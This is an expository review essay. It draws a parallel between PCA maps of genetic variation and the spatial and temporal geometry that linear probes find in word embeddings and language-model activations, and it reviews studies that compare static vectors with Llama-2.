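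where $\bar t_i$ is the average time between genome $i$ and the sample, and $\bar t$ is the average over all pairs. The expected plot therefore depends only on average pairwise coalescence times.

Suppose that two populations separated long ago and have had no contact since, while two others have always been separate but have always exchanged a few migrants. In both cases, two genomes from the same population share a more recent ancestor, on average, than two from different populations. If this difference is the same relative to the length of the tree, each pair of populations is the same distance apart on the first component, and no amount of data will let PCA distinguish a split from steady migration. Other features of the genome might distinguish them, because the average discards information about how coalescence times vary from one stretch of DNA to the next.

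McVean also gives a case in which PCA can measure a process. If a person descends from two known source populations, their position between those populations on the first component gives the proportions of the mixture. But an unmixed third population can also fall between the two, so the position can be interpreted as mixture proportions only with independent evidence of mixing.

### Sampling and the shape of the land

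The map depends on who is sampled. In McVean's two-population case, the larger group always lies nearer the centre of the plot. With 80 genomes from one population and 20 from the other, the smaller group lies four times as far out, because the scores have to average zero. McVean also modelled nine populations on a three-by-three grid with equal migration between neighbours. The plot reproduced the grid when the samples were equal, but stretched and bent it when they were not. McVean's only remedy is to discard data until the groups are closer in size, which is partly why the European study cut its British and Swiss samples.

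Novembre and colleagues found that their first component ran from north-north-west to south-south-east and explained twice as much variance as the second. This might mean that the direction was especially important in European history, but they warned that the distribution of samples also affects the direction and relative strength of the components. Haplotypes, which are stretches of DNA inherited together, become less diverse from south to north, and the researchers thought this was better evidence of the direction's importance.

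The shape of the habitat also affects the order of the components. On a long rectangle, the slowest wave runs along the length. The next slowest is either a full wave along the length or half a wave across the width. If the rectangle is more than twice as long as it is wide, the full wave is slower and comes second, so the first two components form a horseshoe. In a country shaped like Chile, the east-west position of populations would not appear until the third component or later. A dimension's absence from a PCA plot is therefore poor evidence that the data contain no information about it.

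François, Currat and colleagues (2010), in *Principal Component Analysis under Population Genetic Models of Range Expansion and Admixture*, saw the effects of shape in simulations on a realistic outline of Europe, where narrow bridges that were hard to cross joined Scandinavia and the British Isles to the mainland. The second component generally distinguished Scandinavia and the third the British Isles, presumably because these regions were isolated.

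### What the maps could and could not show about farmers

The same simulations more directly tested the original interpretation that a gradient in the first component marks the path of an expansion. François and colleagues simulated farmers spreading across Europe from Anatolia and replacing the hunter-gatherers who lived there. Under the original interpretation, the gradient should have run from south-east to north-west. In 19 of 20 simulations with complete replacement, it ran from south-west to north-east, perpendicular to the expansion. When the expansion started in Spain instead, the gradient was again perpendicular to it in all ten runs.

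François and colleagues attribute this to allele surfing. A few people at the front of an expansion found each new settlement, so a variant that happens to be common among them can become common throughout the land their descendants settle. Different variants spread this way along different parts of the front, creating long sectors that run in the direction of travel. The greatest genetic differences are between neighboring sectors. In later simulations by other researchers, the gradient could run along the expansion or across it, depending on where the samples came from.

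A gradient therefore doesn't establish that a particular migration happened. Gradients appear even without an expansion, and when there has been one, the gradient may point the wrong way. The 90 percent correlation with the dates of early farming is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two smooth gradients across the same continent can easily be correlated even if neither caused the other. Geneticists have since built methods that allow for this, such as the version of PCA in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012).

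The location information is still real. Europeans' genomes contain enough of it to place most people within several hundred kilometres of their origin, whatever history put it there. A map recovered from a language model also contains real location information. The derivation requires only that similarity falls with distance, so it applies equally to the words that appear around city names.

The argument also doesn't rule out a migration of farmers. According to Barbujani, DNA from ancient skeletons has largely confirmed that people from the Near East brought farming into Europe, and many researchers now also accept a later migration from the eastern steppes, close to the one that the 1978 group tentatively suggested from its third map. The skeletons came from people who lived before, during and after the migrations, so geneticists could see the change in ancestry directly.

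## How word co-occurrence produces the same geometry in language models

Place names in text show something like isolation by distance. People who write about a town also write about its neighbours, its region and its roads, so the names of nearby towns tend to appear together and near the same words. If this tendency depends only on distance, the mathematics of the genetic maps also applies to word vectors. Karkada and colleagues worked out the consequences for static embeddings and tested how far they hold in a language model.

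### From counts to vectors

Karkada and colleagues start from a slightly altered form of pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} = 2\tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\,\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)\right).$$

The numerator is actual co-occurrence minus chance co-occurrence, and the denominator is their average. PMI and $M^\star$ nearly agree for weak associations. A pair that appears together twice as often as chance predicts has a PMI of 0.69 and an $M^\star$ of 0.67. They differ for strong associations such as *Bergen* and *fjord*, which appear together at 100 times the chance rate and have a PMI of 4.61 but an $M^\star$ of only 1.96. Because $M^\star$ lies between −2 and 2, a few very strong pairs cannot dominate a least-squares fit.

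Some of the same researchers had shown earlier that training Word2Vec is close to choosing vectors whose dot products reproduce this table. If $W$ holds one vector per row, the training approximately minimises $\|WW^\top - M^\star\|^2$. The best solution with $d$ numbers per word uses the $d$ leading eigenvectors of $M^\star$:

$$W_{i\mu} = \sqrt{\lambda_\mu}\;\phi_\mu(i),$$

where $\phi_\mu(i)$ is the entry for word $i$ in eigenvector $\mu$, and $\lambda_\mu$ is the eigenvalue. A static embedding is therefore much like a geneticist's PCA plot, with a table of word associations in place of a table of genetic similarities. If the vectors are long enough, this also holds for a small family of words, such as the months. PCA on their vectors gives the eigenvectors of their own block of the table, after centring.

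The theory needs one substantial assumption. Each word in the family has a position $x_i$ in time or space, and

$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,\tilde C\big(\mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j)\big).$$

How much more often than chance two words appear together depends only on the distance between their positions, so every entry of $M^\star$ is a function of that distance. January and March, for example, should exceed their chance rate of co-occurrence by exactly as much as June and August do. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because shifting both words by the same amount leaves the value unchanged.

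Real text comes fairly close to this. Karkada and colleagues counted how often words appeared within 16 words of each other in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, giving closer pairs more weight. The association between two months or two years fell roughly exponentially as the time between them grew. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the fit for months on a much smaller sample of Wikipedia. They replaced each entry of the table with the average for all pairs of months the same distance apart, and these averages accounted for 87 percent of the variation in the original entries.

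### Months on a circle, years on a curve

The months form a ring, so the waves from the genetic derivation fit them exactly. Let $x$ run from −1 to 1 over the year. The vector for a month is then proportional to

$$\big[a_1\cos\pi x,\; a_1\sin\pi x,\; a_2\cos 2\pi x,\; a_2\sin 2\pi x,\;\dots\big].$$

The first two numbers trace a circle once a year, and the next two go round twice. For exponential decay on a finely divided ring, the amplitudes follow

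$$a_n^2 = \frac{2\sigma}{1+\pi^2n^2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the distance over which the association falls by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. If that distance is three months, the second pair of components carries about a third as much variance as the first. In three dimensions it bends the circle into a saddle shaped like a Pringle, which other researchers had already seen in language models. In the replication by Storan and colleagues, the first four components matched the predicted waves with an average cosine of 0.96, against 0.35 when they shuffled the months.

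Years do not wrap around, so they lie on an open line. The odd-numbered components are sines and the even-numbered ones are cosines with their mean subtracted, but their frequencies are no longer whole multiples of a basic frequency. For the sines, the frequency $k$ must satisfy $\tan k = -\sigma k$. The first two components again form a horseshoe, and with $\sigma = 2$ they are the same waves Diaconis and colleagues derived.

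Faster waves add ripples to the curve, which earlier studies had also noticed in language models. Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted curve for the years 1700 to 2020 agreed well in shape with Wikipedia embeddings and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Gemma processes a year one digit at a time, and its activations were also similar for years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, a pattern that the theory leaves out.

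### Why a linear probe can read the coordinate

If the inputs to a linear probe are waves, its weighted sum is a Fourier series, which can approximate the coordinate itself. On a ring,

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac12\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac13 \sin 3\pi x - \dots\right).$$

The probe only has to rescale each component to match its coefficient in the series. If the vectors keep the $N$ slowest frequencies, the probe can add up the first $N$ terms and no more. When positions are spread evenly from −1 to 1, their variance is 1/3, and the variance of term $n$ is $2/(\pi^2n^2)$. Term $n$ therefore supplies a share $6/(\pi^2n^2)$ of the total, and the best possible score is

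$$R^2(N) = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n^2}.$$

The table gives this score for a large number of evenly spaced words. It also shows how many leading components are needed to reach each frequency on a ring and on a flat map whose opposite edges join.

| Frequencies kept | Best R² | Components, ring | Components, map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 6 | 28 |
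| 5 | 0.89 | 10 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 20 | 316 |

The score climbs slowly because the target drops suddenly from 12 to 1 between December and January, which are neighbors on the ring. A sum of smooth waves needs many terms to reproduce that jump. An open line has no such jump, and the formula for open lines gives an $R^2$ of 0.97 from the first component alone if the association falls by a factor of $e$ over the full length of the line, or 0.92 if it falls that much over a quarter of the length. The first component puts most of the line in order, and later ones mainly correct the spacing. This may be why Gurnee and Tegmark found that rank correlation rose faster than $R^2$ as they gave their probes more components.

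A probe needs more components to recover a map than a timeline. Only waves that run exactly east to west help predict longitude, and only those that run exactly north to south help predict latitude, but the leading components also include all the diagonal waves of similar frequency. Karkada and colleagues prove that for evenly spaced words in $D$ dimensions, the unexplained share of the variance shrinks in proportion to $r^{-1/D}$, where $r$ is the number of leading components the probe receives. Halving that share takes about twice as many components on a timeline and four times as many on a map.

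Even 316 components is small compared with the 8,192 in an activation of the largest Llama-2 model. If co-occurrence were this regular across the whole world, smooth variation in which words appear together could be enough for a linear probe to reach the 0.911 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported.

Karkada and colleagues checked the predicted rate on static vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. They repeatedly fitted probes to 60 randomly chosen years. The error on those years fell with the number of components as the theory predicts, but the error on the remaining years peaked sharply where the number of components equalled the number of training years, a familiar sign of overfitting. A ridge penalty removed the peak.

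### States, wars and missing months

The geographic test used the 48 contiguous US states. Karkada and colleagues built an artificial table from the distances between the states' centres,

$$M^\star_{ij} = 10\,e^{-d_{ij}/20},$$

with $d_{ij}$ in degrees, adjusted for the narrowing of longitude lines towards the pole. They chose the 10 and the 20 by eye. The table contains no information from text, and its leading eigenvectors, drawn on a map, are slow variations across the country. They set these beside the leading components of three sets of real vectors: Wikipedia word embeddings, the output of EmbeddingGemma (a model that turns a text into a single vector), and activations from Gemma 2 2B. The maps look much alike. For Gemma 2 2B they left out the largest component, because it mostly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the others.

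Distance alone is therefore enough to produce these patterns, but the comparison tests the theory's details only weakly, because almost any similarity that falls with distance gives the same slow waves. Karkada and colleagues note that the result hardly depends on the two numbers they chose. The prompt for both neural models, "The location of the US state" followed by the state's name, may also have made geography more prominent.

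Years offer a more specific test because the symmetry fails at known dates. The curve of Wikipedia year vectors has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that co-occurrence among those years depends on more than the gap between them. These kinks are expected in static vectors, which are built only from co-occurrence counts. The same kinks in a language model's activations would be more interesting but still ambiguous, since a network with a good model of history might also represent 1914 and 1939 as unusual.

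In a third test, Karkada and colleagues removed the most obvious source of the geometry, which is how often month names appear together. They set every month–month entry in the table to the chance level and computed the vectors again. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and 1,000 numbers per word, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors even came close to the original month–month entries.

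The explanation is that many other words also carry information about the season. *Ski* appears with *December* more than with *August*, and *beach* does the reverse. Suppose that each seasonal word $i$ has a favourite time of year $t_i$, and that its frequency at time $t$ is $P_i\,(1 + g(t - t_i))$, where $g$ is a bump centred on zero. If the words at any given time are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

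$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,\big(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big),$$

where $K$ measures how far the two bumps overlap. Translation symmetry now follows from a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects thousands of words. The eigenvalues of the slow waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 144 entries, so the leading eigenvectors hardly move. The limit on vector length matters here, because much longer vectors would have room to record the deletions as well.

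Karkada and colleagues confirmed that the other words were responsible. They could recover the order of the months from a small table of the 12 months and ten seasonal words, again without any month–month associations, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from *one* to *seventeen*. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) give a similar explanation for why *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*. The analogy survives when all the pairs that exemplify it are removed, because attributes such as royalty and gender affect many other words too.

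The same reasoning should apply to maps. Two Norwegian towns could get similar vectors without ever appearing in the same sentence, provided both appear near *fjord*, *ferry* and the same surnames. Editing the training text is therefore a weak way to refute the co-occurrence account, since deleting every sentence that names two towns would leave most of the evidence in place. The reasoning also narrows the dispute, because the time of year is a real feature of the world that affects what people write, and the vectors capture it through its effects on many words. Someone who believes in internal models could reasonably say that a network would begin to acquire one this way.

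### What a single table leaves out

Karkada and colleagues prove their results only for static embeddings. They have some reason to expect the results to extend to language models, since other researchers have found that these models learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones. But unlike static embeddings, a language model's activations depend on context.

The static vector for *May* is out of place among the months because *may* is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when computing the principal components. When they gave Gemma 2 2B the bare names of the months, *May* stayed off the circle formed by the other months in every layer. When they put "The month of the year is" before each name, the distortion faded from layer to layer. The network had used the context to distinguish the month from the verb. The circle could still come from co-occurrence, since Storan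 and colleagues obtained it from counts after separating the two meanings. But a single table of counts that combines all uses of a word cannot describe the change between layers.

Context matters even more for the night sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters on 188 stars, constellations and other objects. Their prompts asked what lies near each object, as in "the closest constellation to X is". They fitted a linear regression from the eight largest components of the activations to positions on the celestial sphere, leaving out one object at a time. Most models reached an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.85 at their best layers, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees. When the prompts were about an object's age, discovery or temperature, the signal almost vanished from those components.

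The exception was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored poorly on this test. But when it was asked directly for coordinates and allowed to reason, it placed over 70 percent of the objects to within one degree. A model can evidently give accurate positions without having a prominent sphere in its activations.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere, and Storan and colleagues extended the theory to answer them. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the eigenvectors are spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of sines and cosines on a ring. The three that vary most slowly give an object's position in three-dimensional space, and they are followed by groups of five and seven that vary faster. In five of the seven models, the components came in roughly this order. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion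 parameters, the average similarity at each angle accounted for only 49 percent of the variation in similarity between objects.

The evidence from text was weaker. In general Wikipedia text, Storan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.01 between co-occurrence and closeness in the sky, because most uses of the names have nothing to do with the sky. They then searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four with a statistically significant correlation, all observing guides. Vectors computed from these guides pointed towards the true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions and 0.92 for Mistral Large 2. Selecting books by this correlation favours a higher cosine, although only about one of the 24 would pass by chance. The researchers estimate that matching the model would take 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind.

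If co-occurrence explains the sphere, it must be co-occurrence in a particular kind of writing, and the network must pick out that kind when the prompt calls for it. A static embedding averages over all kinds of writing. The prompt seems to matter less for towns than for stars, since Gurnee and Tegmark's probe scores hardly changed when they added a question about location. Ordinary text about a town presumably contains a good deal of information about where it is.

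The theory's simplest version assumes that $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the Wikipedia table's eigenvalues are negative. The predicted frequencies and relative amplitudes still fit, but the absolute amplitudes usually don't. The theory also gives each name a single entry in the vocabulary, while nearly all the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets span several tokens, so the network has to build a representation that has no row in the table. Finally, the 48 states share a country and a main language. Across the world, borders and languages would compete much more strongly with distance as influences on co-occurrence.

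### Other explanations of the same shapes

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) treat a concept such as the year as a set of values with distances between them, rather than starting from co-occurrence counts. They prove that if each value has its own direction in activation space, and the cosine between neighbouring directions falls smoothly with the distance between their values, then the length of the resulting curve between two values is proportional to the distance between them.

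Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The years fell in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart. Lengths along the curve fitted well, with a correlation of 0.99, once they replaced the year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the ten years from 1989 to 1999 are 4.6 times as long as those from 1900 to 1910.

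This fits poorly with the strict version of translation symmetry, under which every pair of years a decade apart should be equally similar. Measuring time on the logarithmic scale could restore the symmetry, but that scale was chosen after the plain one failed. The counts from Wikipedia fit the plain gap in years quite well. GPT-2's training text may have had more detail about recent years, or the network itself may have stretched the scale. Counts from GPT-2's own training text could help decide between these explanations.

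Modell and colleagues also give a different reason for the bends in the curve. If the years lay along a simple arc, a later layer could compute little more than the year itself with a weighted sum. If the curve winds through more dimensions, a weighted sum can compute more complicated functions of the year. The theory of Karkada and colleagues derives the bends from text statistics, without assuming that they are useful. Both explanations could be right, since a network might use bends that arise from those statistics.

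The number of dimensions a network has can also affect the shape. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. When the network compressed 10,000 words into 1,000 numbers, the months formed a circle, with *Christmas* and *summer* lying in the direction of the months they appear with. In a toy version with 12 features correlated in a ring, the circle appeared when the network had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each feature had its own direction. The correlations in the data were the same throughout, so the circle in these networks also depended on compression.

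Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that networks learned a geometry even though their task doesn't seem to require compression. They trained transformers and other networks to memorise the links of a graph by naming a neighbour of a given node. The networks arranged the nodes' vectors so that nodes a few steps apart were close together, even if they had never appeared together in training. This happened even when the researchers trained the networks only on single links. A lookup table would have been enough for the task, with an unrelated vector for each node and a separate record of the links.

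The arrangement was useful for finding routes through the graph. In some experiments, Noroozizadeh and colleagues also trained the networks to give the first step of routes up to ten steps long. The networks could then do this for routes they had not seen, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes and in some cases with perfect accuracy. A network with only a lookup table would have to chain up to ten lookups internally, which is very hard to learn without help on the steps in between.

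The usual explanations do not account for the geometry. The networks had enough capacity for a lookup table, and on small graphs they could learn one in about two training steps, while the geometry took about a hundred. For sparse graphs like these, the geometry is also not much more compact than a lookup table. It also appeared in wide networks without the usual penalties on large weights.

These results are still consistent with co-occurrence as the source of the geometry. In the simplest network that Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied, the vectors lined up with the leading eigenvectors of the graph, much as in the theory for words. These eigenvectors carry long-range information because they dominate after many steps along the graph's links. But local associations don't determine how a network will store them, since a lookup table and a map can fit the same pairs equally well. Researchers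 don't yet know why training favours the map in deep networks, so text statistics alone don't fully explain the geometry.

### How far the parallel with genetics holds

The comparison between genomes and language models rests on shared mathematics, and some genetic models have the same form as the theory for words. Bradburd, Ralph and Coop (2013), in *Disentangling the effects of geographic and ecological isolation on genetic differentiation*, model the covariance of allele frequencies as a decreasing function of both geographic and ecological distance. Ecological distance has a counterpart in text, because two towns on opposite sides of a language border probably share fewer neighbouring words than two towns equally far apart in one country.

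A map in a language model's activations is poor evidence that training built something special for geography, because ordinary word associations would produce one anyway. A genetic gradient is similarly poor evidence of a migration.

The parallel is weaker for probes than for PCA. *Novel probabilistic models of spatial genetic ancestry* (2016) explains that PCA merely assumes that genetic distance approximates spatial distance. The comparison of US states also used PCA. A probe is fitted to the true coordinates, so it can also succeed by using unrelated features for individual countries. Even where isolation by distance could explain a probe's score, the score may come from something else.

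The two fields also ask different questions. Geneticists wanted to know what history had produced their data, while language model researchers largely know where their data came from and disagree about what the network does with it.

A genome does not compute with its map, so the comparison with genetics cannot show whether a language model does. A person's position on the first principal component is a sum over nearly 200,000 genetic sites, and no cell calculates it. In a language model, the activation is the input to the next layer, which begins by taking weighted sums of it, as a linear probe does. If a latitude direction helps the network predict text about which of two towns is further north, training can make the network use that direction, even if it first arose from word counts.

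## Running the same probe on static word embeddings

The theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts that co-occurrence alone can produce a map. If so, a linear probe should be able to read coordinates from static word embeddings too. A probe on Llama-2 reaches an R² of about 0.9 for places around the world. Word associations would be a poor explanation of that score if static vectors for the same names reached only 0.1, but the score would be no evidence of anything more than word associations if they also reached 0.9. Static vectors actually score between 0.5 and 0.8, depending mostly on whether they stand for the words in a name or for the place itself.

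### Maps from newspapers and from Middle-earth

Researchers were drawing maps from word counts long before Llama-2. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) hypothesized that "cities that are located together are debated together". They applied latent semantic analysis (LSA) to samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s. LSA is an early method that counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts into a vector for each word, here of 300 numbers. They then placed 50 large US cities on a plane so that cities with similar vectors were close together. The layout's correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Students in Memphis who marked the same cities on a blank sheet did better. Their average placements correlated with longitude at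 0.81, against 0.61 for the best newspaper.

*Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (Louwerse and Benesh, 2012) does the same with Tolkien's *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*. How often city names appear together in these books predicts the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth. Because Middle-earth is fictional, the pattern can only have come from how Tolkien wrote about it.

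*Reconstructing Maps from Text* later reported that traditional word-vector models could rebuild a map only when city names appeared together. By contrast, Karkada and colleagues recovered the circle of months even after deleting every direct association between months. Perhaps fewer other words indicate which cities are close to each other than which months are.

*Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that the layouts of 2009 used no coordinates, so a map and its mirror image fitted the similarities equally well. A regression on known coordinates fixes the orientation and can also pick out the parts of the vectors that matter for location. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) fitted logistic regressions to Word2Vec vectors for named entities, computed from 100 billion words of news, to predict facts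 about 1,645 cities and 260 countries. The plain similarity between two cities' vectors had a correlation of only 0.45 with their closeness, while the distances between the predicted coordinates of held-out cities had a correlation of 0.88 with the true distances. For countries, the correlation between predicted and true distances was 0.49.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, came closest to the comparison needed to resolve this dispute. They fitted probes to 3,527 cities using Word2Vec and five small language models, and measured how far each probe's average error fell below that of a probe trained on shuffled answers. With a linear probe, Word2Vec cut the error by 50 percent and GPT-2 by 36 percent. Only the large version of BERT, an early Google model, beat Word2Vec, with 56 percent. The test may have underestimated the language models, because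 they averaged each model's last four layers instead of looking for the best one, and did not tune the probe's penalty for each model.

Gurnee and Tegmark thought that Liétard and colleagues had found little geography because their largest model had only 345 million parameters. They criticized the other studies for having too few cities and weak correlations. That is fair to Louwerse and Zwaan's 2009 study but not to Gupta and colleagues, who had over a thousand cities and a correlation of 0.88. Gupta and colleagues' two figures for the same city vectors also suggest that the 2009 correlations were weak partly because of how Louwerse and Zwaan read the vectors. None of these studies had tested static vectors on the names that Gurnee and Tegmark used, so nobody knew how much of the 0.9 such vectors might account for.

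### Setting up a fair comparison

Barenholtz ran that test on the world places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark released. The idea is to repeat their experiment and change only the vectors. For each name $e$, look up its words in a static embedding and average their vectors:

$$s_e = \frac{1}{|V_e|}\sum_{w\in V_e} v_w,$$

where $V_e$ is the set of words in the name that the embedding's vocabulary includes, and $v_w$ is the vector for word $w$. Stack these averages into a matrix, with one row per name, and put it in place of the activations in the ridge regression. Fit the probe on Gurnee and Tegmark's training names, choosing the penalty by cross-validation within them, and compute R² on their test names. The whole procedure is cheap and needs no access to the language model. A few choices along the way can favour one side or the other.

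**Which embedding.** Static embeddings differ a good deal in how much geography they contain. Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, compared sixteen sets of vectors on 440 cities. They fitted a linear map from the vectors to points on a globe, which avoids the artificial break in longitude at the date line. They used 124 cities for training and 316 for testing. These are some of their results:

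| Vectors | Numbers per word | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Cities placed at random | – | 10,007 km |
| GloVe, 6 billion words | 50 | 3,086 km |
| GloVe, 6 billion words | 300 | 2,116 km |
| GloVe, 840 billion words | 300 | 1,681 km |
| Word2Vec, five-word window | 300 | 1,642 km |
| fastText | 300 | 1,429 km |
| LSA | 300 | 1,159 km |

LSA, the oldest method in the table, did best, perhaps because it counts words across whole documents and not just a few words to either side. Barenholtz tested GloVe, Word2Vec, fastText and Wikipedia2Vec, but not LSA, so word counts might achieve higher static scores than that paper reports.

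Konkol and colleagues dropped cities whose names have several words, such as New York. Barenholtz instead averages the vectors of the words in a name, because dropping these names isn't an option for a dataset full of entries like "St. Peter's Basilica". The average is a crude substitute. The vector for Salt Lake City becomes a blend of the vectors for *salt*, *lake* and *city*, and none of those words has much to do with Utah.

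GloVe has a vector for at least one word in 85 percent of the place names and 98 percent of the people's names. The place names it lacks are probably more obscure than the rest, so a language model tested on all the names would have a harder task than GloVe. For the main comparison, Barenholtz therefore tested every representation on the same 6,690 places and 7,316 people, all of which GloVe covers.

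A Llama-2-7B activation has 4,096 numbers and a static vector usually has 300, so the language model's probe has far more weights to fit. When Barenholtz reduced the activations to their 300 largest principal components, computed from the training names alone, Llama-2's scores fell by no more than 0.02.

**Choice of layer.** A static embedding has one vector per word, while Llama-2-7B has 32 layers to choose from. Trying every layer on the test names and reporting the best would give the language model 32 chances at a high score. Barenholtz instead set aside a fifth of the training names, chose the layer that did best on those, refitted the probe on all the training names, and used the test names once. This procedure selected layer 24 for both places and people.

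Konkol and colleagues found that most of the cities with the largest errors shared a name with something more famous. Text about Kobe Bryant strongly influences the vector for *Kobe*, as text about the German chancellor does for *Bismarck*. Averaging word vectors makes this worse for people's names, since the vectors for *Carl* and *Sagan* also reflect everyone else with those names. A language model can use the two words together to work out who is meant. Choosing different word vectors can't solve this problem, and Barenholtz dealt with it separately by using vectors for the places and people themselves.

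### About half the variance

By Gurnee and Tegmark's measure, which averages the R² for latitude and longitude, the averaged word vectors reach 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText. For year of death, the scores are 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57. The next table compares two of these embeddings with Llama-2-7B on the names that GloVe covers:

| Representation | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
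|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec, average of words | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, last token before any layer | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, average of tokens before any layer | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24, cut to 300 components | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Word averages therefore account for about half the variance. Llama-2-7B does much better, with an advantage over GloVe of between 0.28 and 0.41. To check whether a few countries or centuries could be responsible for this advantage, Barenholtz repeatedly resampled whole countries and whole centuries, and the advantage remained.

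Barenholtz reported higher static scores for places, up to 0.87, in the first version of the paper. Those scores came from a set of 100 cities, only about 20 of which were in the test set. The current version drops the small city sets and relies on the thousands of names that Gurnee and Tegmark used.

Barenholtz tested what information a probe on GloVe could use by measuring how similar about 16,000 common words are to each of 33,500 place names, then looking for words whose similarity rises or falls with latitude or longitude. The words most associated with eastern places include *learnt*, *organising*, *centred* and *privatisation*, British spellings that writers use more about Europe, Asia and Africa than about the Americas. Western places are close to *ucla*, *purdue* and *anaheim*, and southern ones to *madagascar*, *australians* and *dengue*. The northern words include *theorem*, *xerox*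 and *caterpillar*, which Barenholtz doesn't try to interpret. No single word has a correlation above 0.45 with either coordinate, but a linear probe can combine many such weak correlations because it takes a weighted sum of all 300 numbers in a GloVe vector.

Most of the latitude signal in the GloVe vectors remained after Barenholtz removed the 20 main directions spanned by country names, which are obvious geographic clues. R² for latitude fell by 0.095, compared with 0.032 when the removed directions came from matched sets of random words.

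Averaged word vectors do no better than Garg's spelling baseline, which scores 0.61 on world places and 0.60 on historical figures. The two studies did not use identical methods, so the small differences mean little, but some of the static score may come from the language a name is in. A name that includes *Saint*, *San* or *São* reveals a lot about its location, whether the probe is given the letters or a vector for the word. fastText, which builds its word vectors partly from runs of characters, has the highest score of the three. The word-average result is therefore weaker evidence that word associations contain geographic information than it first appears.

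### Where in the network the advantage arises

Language models also contain static embeddings. Before the first layer, the network looks up a vector for each token, which is the same wherever the token appears. Researchers call this layer 0. A probe on layer 0 shows how much geographic information the network has before it processes any context.

At layer 0, the last token of a name has no information about the tokens before it, so "Iowa's Dallas County" is represented only by the last token of *County*. A probe on this token still gets an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, about the same as the word averages. For people, the R² is only 0.31, presumably because it is hard to tell when someone lived from the end of their surname.

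The score at layer 0 could be low just because most of the name is missing. Barenholtz therefore also averaged the input vectors of all the tokens in each name, as with the static embeddings. The score for year of death rose to 0.52, while the scores for places hardly changed. Pythia-2.8B gave almost identical results. The rest of the increase to 0.88 and 0.78 happens inside the layers.

Barenholtz infers that assembling names from several tokens does not explain the gain. This is true if assembly only means pooling the tokens. But a network that reads *Carl* and then *Sagan* can also recognise that together they refer to one astronomer and use what it has learned about him, which an average cannot do. Identifying the place or person might therefore account for much of the gain, even if the network adds only a set of associations.

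### Vectors for places instead of names

Entity vectors make it possible to test this. Wikipedia2Vec learns a vector for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word, using links between articles to tell which article a mention refers to. The city of Bismarck and the chancellor therefore have separate vectors. These vectors are still static, but each one already represents a specific place or person rather than an ambiguous name.

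Barenholtz compared them with the other representations on the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have one:

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
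| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

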